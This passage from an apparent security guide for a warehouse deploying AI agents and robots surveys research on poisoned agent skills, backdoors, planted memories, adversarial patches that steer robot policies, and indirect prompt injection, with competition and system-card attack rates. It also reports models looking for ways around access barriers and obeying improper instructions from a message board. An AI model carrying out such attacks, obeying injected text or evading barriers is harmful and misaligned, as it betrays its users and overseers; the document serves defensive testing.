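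Most of the attacks so far are crude. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected from ClawHub, 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A company that refused any skill requiring an outside download would have avoided most of them, at least until attackers changed their method. Automatic scanners can help too. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 83% of the flagged skills on which reviewers reached a decision were malicious. Of these malicious skills, 82 hid the harmful part inside a working tool. The 83% figure does not measure how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

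Reviewers will have more trouble with skills that contain their own small neural network. In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to recognise a combination of ordinary settings in a request. When the settings matched, the skill took a hidden action; otherwise it worked as advertised. Across eight networks, the hidden action followed 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests on average. Accuracy on normal requests fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points.

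A reviewer can't read the trigger from the network's weights, but the hidden action still has to be somewhere in the skill. A careful reviewer might therefore ask why a tool for summarising text contains code that does something else. Tie and colleagues ran their tests in a simulated system, used a harmless action (writing a marker file) and did not test any defences.

The warehouse should install only skills that someone has read, lock each skill to the version that was reviewed so that the publisher can't replace it later, and refuse bundled networks unless there is a good reason for them. A reviewer will not find a trigger inside a network, and a review applies only to the version that the reviewer saw.

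### Poisoned memory

Memory is the easiest part of an agent to poison after delivery, because the agent writes to it during normal work. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. They sent an agent a Discord message containing a harmless question and a false record of an earlier conversation. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked the same agent to transfer test currency, it sent the money to the attacker. All of the agent's users shared one memory, so the victim did not need any contact with the attacker.

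The team also compared planted memories with ordinary prompt injection in a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks. The strongest of the four models resisted nearly all the injected prompts, but planted memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time. Those models are now old, and the researchers wrote the false entries straight into memory, so the figure doesn't account for the difficulty of planting them. The reason for the gap probably still applies, though. A saved record looks like the agent's own experience and doesn't need to contain anything resembling an order.

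Warnings in the agent's instructions stopped only about 30% of the planted memories in a set of simpler, single-step tasks. Fine-tuning a 14B model on examples of the attack reduced the attack's success rate on those tasks from 85.1% to 1.7% (2 of 121 attempts), but this result only covers attacks similar to those in the training examples.

Patlan and colleagues call for integrity checks on stored context. In practice, each entry should record who or what supplied it, when it arrived, and which earlier entries it draws on. Agents often summarise old notes into new ones, so without a record of those links, deleting a note would leave its effects in the summaries. The warehouse should also keep suppliers' text separate from supervisors' decisions, and save regular copies of the memory so that staff can restore an earlier version. With good records of sources, staff can remove everything that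 came from one supplier without losing a week of useful notes.

These measures cannot recover a pallet that has already left the building, and staff have to notice a problem before they can undo it. Checking entries for accuracy can also miss an attack. In one test, Jiao and colleagues added the trigger word to a true and sensible entry in a driving system's knowledge base. The entry was harmless by itself but set off a backdoor in the model whenever the system retrieved it. When they wrote the entry for a very specific traffic scene, the model took the wrong action in 95% to 100% of tests. With a more general scene, the system retrieved the entry only about a third of the time.

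### Tests in the buyer's own environment

A buyer can test the finished agent without knowing how an attacker might have poisoned it. The test should run on a copy of the buyer's own systems, with real folder names, suppliers, web pages and customer records but with private details replaced, because a natural trigger may appear there but not in a public benchmark. The tester wouldn't have to guess an exact file path, because in experiments by Hu and colleagues the backdoor worked just as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data. If a backdoor is as strong as the one in their 4B model and activates independently on each task, testing five different tasks that contain the trigger has about a 97% chance of revealing it.

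The tester has to check every command and message the agent sends, as well as whether it finished the job. In an example trace from *Malice in Agentland*, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server and then completed the order correctly. A test that scored only the order would have passed the agent. The tests should also cover each kind of work the agent will do, because a backdoor planted through one kind may or may not work in another. When 5% of the retail traces were poisoned, the backdoor worked in 82% of airline tasks in the 7B model but only 1% in the 3B model.

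Reading all those commands takes time, and another language model can do some of it, though not reliably. Boisvert and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5 look for malicious actions. GPT-5 mini caught every one on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on the customer service tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer should test the reviewing model by adding a few harmless "leaks" to the logs and counting how many it finds.

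Testing is least useful against a rare trigger, such as an arbitrary string of characters, because a tester has almost no chance of guessing it and it won't appear in the buyer's systems until the attacker puts it there. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run and limiting the agent's permissions, since a planted command has to pass through the same tools as any other, whatever triggered it.

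## Testing against altered observations

A decision model with clean training data and clean weights can still act wrongly if someone alters its observations. An attacker might stick a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on a shelf, or alter the video on its way from the camera to the model. An adversarial patch usually contains no readable message, so a filter that looks for hostile text will not detect it.

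### How a small change alters an action

A neural network combines thousands of pixel values into each number it outputs. Suppose, as a simplification, that a joint command between −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and that brightness runs from 0 to 1. Moving every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the command by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the rest, so that every change pushes the same way. The shift is then

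10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,

or half the joint's range, and a person would barely see a difference in the picture. Real networks are not simple sums, but they behave enough like one over small changes for this to work. A patch makes larger changes to a smaller area.

The attacker usually wants one pattern that works in many scenes, because the robot and the objects will move. They therefore look for the change δ, within some limits, that minimises

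the average over scenes o of ‖π(o + δ) − a*‖²

where o + δ is the observation with the change in place, π gives the policy's action, and a* is the action the attacker wants. The limits might be that the patch covers at most 5% of the image. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can instead maximise the distance from the correct action. For a printed patch, the attacker also averages over different angles and lighting.

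### Why one wrong action leads to others

When a robot moves its arm the wrong way, its next observation changes, perhaps to one absent from the demonstrations it was trained on, and it is then more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. It doesn't arise when a program labels photographs, because a wrong label doesn't change which photograph comes next.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is

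1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot recovers. If each error affects only the step on which it happens, the robot loses half a step on average. If it never recovers, it loses every step from the first error onwards, an average of about 107 of the 500. On a 1,000-step task, it would lose about 368, more than three times as many for twice the length.

The classic result, from Ross and Bagnell in 2010, puts a ceiling on this loss. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it, a policy that copies an expert and errs with probability ε at each step falls short of the expert by at most about

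min{H, εH²}

over a task of H steps. In the example, εH² is 250, so the true loss of 107 is well inside the limit. The paper also proves that no learning method can avoid the H² growth in every case, even if it can question the expert during training.

Most real tasks are easier than the worst case. DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), lets the policy act, has an expert give the right action for each situation the policy reached, and retrains it on those answers. If a single mistake never sets the policy back more than μ steps, DAgger replaces H² with μH, according to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023). With μ = 10, the limit in the example falls from 250 steps to 5. The method takes many hours of an expert's time. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that some of the benefit of expert correction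 may have nothing to do with the length of the task.

All of this assumes that errors are accidental. A patch, however, keeps shifting the robot's actions while it is in view, often in a similar direction. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the lasting damage in a simulator. They showed OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, a patch covering 5% of the image, then removed it and let the robot continue with a clean view. In comparison runs, they used either a random pattern of the same size or action errors as large as those the patch caused, but in one arbitrary direction. The table gives the share of long tasks that the robot still completed.

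| Action chunks after the patch took effect | Patch | Equally large errors in one direction | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

The patch leads the robot into situations that are unusually hard to recover from, though the experiment does not explain why. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ran out of time, so a robot with longer to finish might do better. But a guard that takes five chunks, or two seconds, to notice a patch will often be too late to save the task.

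Attackers don't need to see the whole task in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a fixed patch from only the opening part of a run. It still disrupted the rest, in simulation and on real robots.

### From making a robot fail to steering it

As with backdoors, the easiest goal is to make a task fail. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures. OpenVLA failed every simulated task when the patches were made with white-box access, and 86.0% of runs when they were made with access only to the model's outputs. It also failed 23.5% of runs with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in the same place, so the attack itself accounts for about half of the 86.0%.

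In the white-box tests, patches covering up to 1% of the image had a modest effect, while those covering 2% caused failure in 77% of runs and those covering 5% caused failure in 99%. The black-box attack used about 200,000 queries per patch by default, which a vendor that monitors its service has a fair chance of noticing. The vendor would not see these queries if the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the model.

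Han and colleagues also made a real robot take a chosen action by showing it a printed patch. The robot, a Franka arm, was putting a slice of bread into a basket. It froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they took the patch away, and froze again when they put it back. This was a demonstration, and they give no success rate.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tests an attack that redirects a robot to a different task. A printed patch on the wall made a low-cost physical robot arm pick up a watch when its instruction was to pick up a toy bee. The attack worked in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a simpler attack, but a difference of four trials could easily be chance. The new method recalculates the target action for the situations that the patch leads to, which is a sensible response to compounding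 error. Patches of this type transferred poorly between versions of another model, succeeding at most 12% of the time.

In June 2026, Yin, Chai and colleagues went further in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* by steering robots continuously. They attacked diffusion policies, which produce a movement by removing noise in stages, much as π0's flow-matching expert does. They computed one patch for each of four directions, and a human operator watched the robot and switched between the patches with a keyboard. The operators reached the target they had chosen in all 40 attempts on each of four tasks, three in simulation and one with a real wheeled robot.

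The human operator was essential to this result. Individual patches pushed the robot in the intended direction only 66% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and the type of policy, and a robot shown a single patch drifted off course. The operator corrected the drift, so errors that would have spoiled a fixed attack did not build up.

The attack needs white-box access and control of the video stream, and each patch covered a quarter of the image. The policies were also small and trained for a single task. Someone who has broken into a warehouse's camera network may have simpler ways to do damage. Still, the experiment is a good reason to encrypt and authenticate the video between camera and model, which would stop this version of the attack.

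### Whether a patch works on other models

Transfer matters because many buyers will keep their model's weights secret. In the broadest test, Liu, Lin and colleagues (*One Patch, Many Policies*, November 2026) computed a patch on one open model, FastWAM, and tried it unchanged on four others. Three of the five are world action models, which choose actions using predictions of how the scene will change. The patch was a 25-centimetre square placed under an object the robot had to handle. The table gives the share of simulated tasks completed, averaged over four groups of tasks.

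| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (white-box) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The attacker can also choose which object to disrupt. In six tasks with two objects to move, the team put the patch under the second one. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot handled the first object correctly. Warehouse staff could see a robot that handles every product well except one, and might attribute the failures to that product's packaging.

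The patch's position made a large difference. With the same patch elsewhere on the table, the models completed about 51% to 91% of tasks. A tester who tries a patch in only one convenient spot could badly underestimate the patch's effect.

These results are the strongest sign so far that keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection. The team also disrupted a real robot with printed versions of the patch. However, all five models performed tasks from the same simulated benchmark, and the attackers computed the patch from recordings of that benchmark, so a patch made this way may transfer less well to a model that a warehouse has trained on its own shelves and boxes.

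### Opponents that exploit a policy

An attacker can also change what a policy observes by behaving in ways the policy handles badly. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make another agent fail, using legitimate actions rather than altered pixels. In the best-known case, from the board game Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that they played poorly by normal standards but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same strategy beat other Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

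*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on positions built by hand, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, in which the opponent exploits a ring-shaped group of stones.

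Go programs have fixed rules and a perfect view of the board, and they can play huge numbers of practice games. A warehouse robot has none of these advantages, but an attacker can't easily rehearse against it millions of times without a copy of its policy and a good simulator. The warehouse's tests should include people and vehicles that cut in, hesitate or block the robot on purpose, because ordinary traffic won't show how it responds to someone trying to confuse it.

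### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked observations, paired with the correct actions, to the training data. Wu and colleagues tested three versions of it against new patches of the same type, which stayed in view. They used only situations from which the original model could have recovered with a clean view. On the long tasks, the original model succeeded in 7.7% of these cases. Success rose to between 41% and 49% when a retrained model took over after one action chunk, but only to 21% or 22% when it took over after five. The delay therefore mattered much more than the choice of version.

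Retraining hardly affected performance in ordinary scenes. Training with simple image variation, such as changes in colour and brightness, did not help at all against patches, so a vendor's statement that it trains on "varied images" offers little reassurance about them.

The Go results are a reason to be cautious about the larger numbers. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same family of patches, and nobody computed new patches against the retrained version. A buyer should ask for a test with new patches, because an attacker who has the weights will compute them. The vendor also has to repeat the work each time it updates the model.

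### Checking the cameras against other sensors

A second camera is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The patches in Wu and colleagues' tests appeared in both the fixed camera and the one on the robot's wrist, and Liu, Lin and colleagues computed theirs to work in both views. A different kind of sensor is a better check. A depth camera measures shape and a scale measures weight, and a flat print hardly changes either. For instance, if the VLA picks up what should be a two-kilogram box and the scale reads 300 grams, a simple program can stop the job. Such sensors cost money to install and calibrate. They also let an attacker halt the robots just by making two sensors disagree.

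Most robots already measure their own joint positions, and a patch in front of a camera can't change those readings. Wang, Li and Xu used this fact to build a defence in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (November 2026). They noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the model perceives the robot. Some make the model respond as if there were a second robot at the patch, while others hide the real robot from the model.

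The defence, which requires no retraining, first uses the joint readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then uses the model's internal features to find where the model has located the arm. If the two positions are too far apart, the defence raises an alarm and masks the most suspicious parts of the image until the positions agree again.

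With a fixed alarm threshold, the check caught an average of 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. On a real arm, a patch cut success from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20, and the defence raised it to 16 of 20.

False alarms build up over a task just as errors do. At a rate of 0.9% per check, a job with 60 checks would have about a 42% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. False alarms did little harm in the simulated tests, where masking part of a clean image changed the success rate by at most three percentage points. They would do much more harm if the robot stopped at every alarm.

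Wang, Li and Xu also tested patches designed with full knowledge of the detector. Patches that evaded it lost most of their effect, though the team tried only one type of attack, one model and one group of tasks. They acknowledge a more basic gap, which is that the defence would miss a patch that changes how the model perceives an object but not how it perceives the robot. The patch that swapped the watch for the bee may be of this kind. The defence also depends on accurate camera calibration. A camera knocked only a few degrees out of place can set off the alarm, which is a nuisance but alerts staff that the camera needs straightening.

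### Guarantees for one image and for a whole task

Every defence described so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A certified defence instead proves that no patch up to a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount. One established method for image classifiers covers part of the picture with a mask and tries enough positions that any patch of the permitted size is completely hidden in at least one. If the label stays the same when a second mask is added in each position, the software can safely accept it.

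Three things make this harder for a robot. First, a label is either the same or different, but two good movements are rarely identical, so somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable. Second, the guarantee covers only one decision, and a task needs many. If each decision in a 60-decision task independently had a 99% chance of passing the check, all 60 would pass only 55% of the time. Third, small permitted differences can accumulate, so a robot could stay within the tolerance at every step and still end up a few centimetres from the cup.

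Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tackled the first two problems in *CertVLA*. They measured how much masking normally changes a robot's movements and used this to set the tolerance. The software certifies a run only if every decision in it passes. The third problem remains because the proof that a certified run completes its task assumes that movements within the tolerance always lead to success. In the team's simulations of patch attacks, certification sometimes lagged far behind performance.

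| Model | Tasks completed with the defence | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |

On a real robot running π0.5, a patch reduced success from nine of ten trials to four. The defence raised it to six, but only three of those successes were certified. Ten trials are too few for firm conclusions, but in this test a company that let the robot act only with a certificate would have lost half of its successful runs.

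Certification is also slow. With 64 mask positions, as in some of Lu and colleagues' tests, certifying one decision takes at least 66 runs of the model instead of one. A powerful computer can do many of these runs at once, but a robot with a small onboard processor may not be able to. Li and colleagues warn that a safety check that adds delay can make a correct decision arrive too late to help. The guarantee also no longer holds if the patch is larger than the permitted size, and an attacker can exceed that size by printing a bigger patch or putting it closer to the camera. Allowing for larger patches reduced both the success rate and the share of certified runs.

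### A test in the warehouse

The warehouse does not have the VLA's weights, so the model's vendor should compute the strongest patches and test them on the version it ships, with any defence switched on. The people who design the patches need to know how the defence works. The warehouse can then print the patches and try them on its own robots, at low speed and with nobody nearby.

The testers should run each job from the same starting positions with nothing added, with a random pattern and with the computed patch. They should put the patterns under or beside the objects the robot handles, as well as on walls and shelves. In some runs they should remove the patch after a second or two to see whether the robot recovers. They should also record what the robot did when it failed, because a success rate counts a robot that freezes in an empty aisle the same as one that drives a pallet into a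 rack.

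## Testing against injected instructions

In a prompt injection, the model reads the attacker's words correctly but acts on them as if its user had written them, whereas an adversarial patch makes a model misread a scene.

### One channel for orders and information

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a customer types a name into a web form, a well-written program passes it to the database in a slot reserved for data, and the database never runs the contents of that slot as a command. A language model has no such slot. Given the user's request u and the outside content x, it computes

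p(a | u, x),

the probability of each next action a. The model has to infer which words in the combined sequence count as orders.

An agent can't ignore the content it reads, x. If a user asks it to answer every customer who wants a refund, the customers' emails rightly determine whom it answers. Ideally x would supply facts and the user's request, u, would alone set the goal, but nothing in the network enforces that division.

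Suppose a clerk asks an agent to list delivery times for packing tape from three suppliers. The agent opens each supplier's site and takes a screenshot. One page has a line of small grey text asking AI assistants to put this supplier first. The screenshot becomes tokens in the same sequence as the clerk's request, and the agent writes its list. If the agent puts that supplier first because of the line, the injection has worked. The clerk gets accurate delivery times and has no reason to question their order. The same page may also tell customers to order before noon for same-day dispatch, an instruction the agent should probably pass on.

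Suppose a supervisor tells a warehouse robot to put a box of mugs on shelf 4, but somebody has taped a note there saying that mugs go on shelf 6. The planner reads the note correctly and writes an instruction to use shelf 6, and the VLA carries it out without error. The note would look the same whether a colleague wrote it because shelf 4 is broken or a visitor wrote it as a joke.

### A public competition

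*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a screen (8). In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. All the harmful actions were similarly close to the agent's real task but clearly against the user's interests.

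In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of this. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. In seven scenarios only the action was checked, and in two only the reply. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. A log of the agent's actions usually exists, but it is too long for most people to check.

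Requiring concealment lowers the published success rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the concealment test in about half of those. Its published rate is therefore 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. The lowest was 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The rate for the action alone is more relevant to a company that would suffer the damage whether or not the user noticed.

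The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, submitted or not, which gives 3.2% across the competition. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus 4.5, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

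Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by those that operate a screen (3.1%) and those that write code (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lower because those scenarios used transcripts from real coding sessions, which may look more like the models' safety training data. If so, artificial tests may overstate the risk in real use.

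More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science exam correlated weakly with attack success, and the correlation could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had about the same exam score, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half of Gemini's rate. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

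After the competition, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A buyer who tests an agent with old attacks collected from weak models could therefore be reassured by a result that is weak evidence of security. One participant used a single template, with small changes of wording, for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

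### Why these are not rates for real use

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out or guess which tools an agent has and what its user has asked for. The organisers also had vendors switch off their usual filters. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

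Some features of the competition made attacks harder. For example, an attacker could not build up a deception over several turns. Nobody measured what happens when an injection enters the agent's memory and affects later tasks. Most of the models ran without "thinking", the step in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this could have changed the results in either direction.

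Estimating a rate for real use would also require knowing how often agents encounter hostile text, which a competition cannot measure. An agent that reads only a company's own manuals may never see any, but one that reads thousands of outside emails a day could be at risk even at a rate of 0.5%, if many of those emails were hostile and the attackers knew how the agent was set up.

### What the system cards show

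Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that improves its injections by trial and error. When the model operated a graphical interface with thinking on and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Shade succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios when given 200 attempts. Safeguards cut these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In coding tasks, no attack on the model succeeded, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test scenarios were simple and the model could always find the injected text.

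Results were much better five months later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts on a graphical interface, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. In a separate browser test, professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, they succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off, compared with 81 and 60 for the previous model, Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

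Gray Swan has also turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. In July, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed against Opus 5 was 2.0%, averaged over 28 scenarios. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 used a larger version of the benchmark, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on almost the same set of attacks, which allows a rough comparison between the companies.

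| Model | Developer | At least one success in 15 attempts | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the companies tested their models under different conditions. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection but left on other filters, which pass some requests to an older model. Google's 9.2% is for a Flash model, which belongs to its lighter range, so it may not represent Google's best. But the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models is large enough to take seriously.

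The average for Fable 5.1 also combines different results for different kinds of work: 4.1% on graphical interfaces, 0.3% for coding and zero for calling tools. For a company whose agent fills in forms on a screen, the 4.1% is the relevant figure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer versions since, and a buyer needs figures for the version it will run.

### "Solved" or much reduced

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the absence of successful attacks in the browser test, and contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. There is a decent case for the optimistic view. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in most of these scenarios, and one model generation plus two layers of filtering reduced that number to zero.

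The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The sample of 129 scenarios is small, and Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 card, where the browser test has 110 scenarios, that the attacks were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused on newer ones. Attackers who could study the newer model and its safeguards might do better. One of these old attacks still got through the full safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic describes the successful attacks in this test as low in severity.

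Coding tests give the clearest sign that attackers can catch up. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with the model's thinking turned on. "Probes" are filters that check each tool result before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios beaten with probes |
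|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Both tests used the same models, and only the attacker improved. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade on the 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each, so Anthropic reasonably calls this a stress test rather than a forecast. But an attacker who can buy the same coding agent can also practise on it.

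The later card also corrects results from earlier tests, in which some runs of the Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had thinking switched on. In the corrected results for graphical interfaces, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 without thinking is 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in the July card. A buyer who switched thinking off to save time or money would have relied on the wrong figure.

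"Much reduced" is therefore the better description. Instructions that an attacker plants on a web page for any agent to read now seem unlikely to work on the best-defended products. But a skilled attacker who knows the setup and can keep trying still has a good chance of succeeding, at least in coding.

### Signs that a robot should obey

These system-card tests involved code, tools, browsers and screens, but no robots. There is also less research on robots, and Liu and colleagues found little on messages between them. Google DeepMind's score for resisting jailbreaks does not measure resistance to injected instructions, because a jailbreak comes from the user. A robot's language-model planner probably has the same weakness to injected instructions as other agents.

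Robots pose a further difficulty because they should obey some signs. A cleaner who puts out a wet-floor sign is not the robot's user, but the robot should still slow down or go around. A planner trained to ignore every written instruction in its surroundings would resist the note about the mugs, but it would also drive past a notice saying that people are working in the aisle.

Software agents face a similar problem when a system denies them access or displays a policy warning, because the message arrives in a tool result, where an injection would also appear. OpenAI tested whether models respect such barriers in simulated office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and outside controls might have stopped many of these attempts, but 19% would be far too high for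 a robot near people.

Astra also resisted injections better than Sol, so a model can improve at both this and heeding warnings. If a vendor reports only how often its model resists hostile text, the model may have scored well by ignoring warnings too, so buyers should ask for both results.

An agent must also decide whether messages from other machines carry authority. Another OpenAI test gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the improper instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke compliance, so the 52% rate does not show how often this happens in normal use.

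In the warehouse, one robot might tell the others that an aisle is blocked, and they should take that into account. If it tells them to send all phones to dock 2, they should check with the supervisor's system. An attacker who controls one robot can send either message in the correct format. Authentication would show which robot sent the message but not whether an attacker controls that robot.

The warehouse can test its planner by running the same job with no sign, with a genuine safety sign and with a harmless note that gives a different destination. The planner passes only if it obeys the safety sign and keeps to the supervisor's destination despite the note. The testers should vary the note's wording, position and apparent author, then repeat the test with parcel labels, web pages, stock records and messages from a second robot. As in the competition, they should judge the robot's actions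 and its report separately.

Testing should include human attackers who can see the results and try again with the defences switched on. Anthropic said in an article on its browser agent that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. An automated attacker can then try many variations of the attacks that people find.

### Training the model to resist

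The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red, then used its injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells, so customers do not get a tool for writing attacks.

The training worked better against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, than against attacks hidden in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its hidden ones. With further training of this kind, OpenAI reduced the second figure to 0.21% for Astra. These tests use the same family of attacker as the training, so Gray Swan's 8.5% within 15 attempts is a more independent check, although it measures something different.

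Training adds no delay while the agent is working and protects the model wherever a customer uses it, but it does not guarantee protection. The competition included SecAlign, a model Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, and participants successfully attacked it too.

An agent trained to distrust outside instructions may be less useful when a user wants it to follow instructions in a document. For example, if a clerk asks it to process a delivery according to the supplier's handling sheet, it may skip the sheet or keep asking for permission. Buyers should include such jobs in their tests and count how many the agent completes, because a vendor can always reduce attack success by making the model more cautious.

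Letting the model think before it acts often helps, but takes longer and costs more. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without. Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking on an older Gray Swan benchmark, where at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 21.7% of cases, compared with 14.8% without thinking. Anthropic could not explain this result and did not find the same pattern in its other tests.

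### Filtering what comes in and what goes out

A classifier is a separate model that labels text or actions as suspicious. Anthropic's probes check incoming tool results for injected instructions. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a second classifier that can block dangerous actions. To succeed, hostile text has to get past the probes and then cause an action that the second classifier doesn't block. This combination produced the zeros in the browser tests.

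Probes alone help less consistently. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, but in the corrected test on graphical interfaces the rate was 0.18% with or without them. They may also miss the note about the mugs, because it contains nothing hostile.

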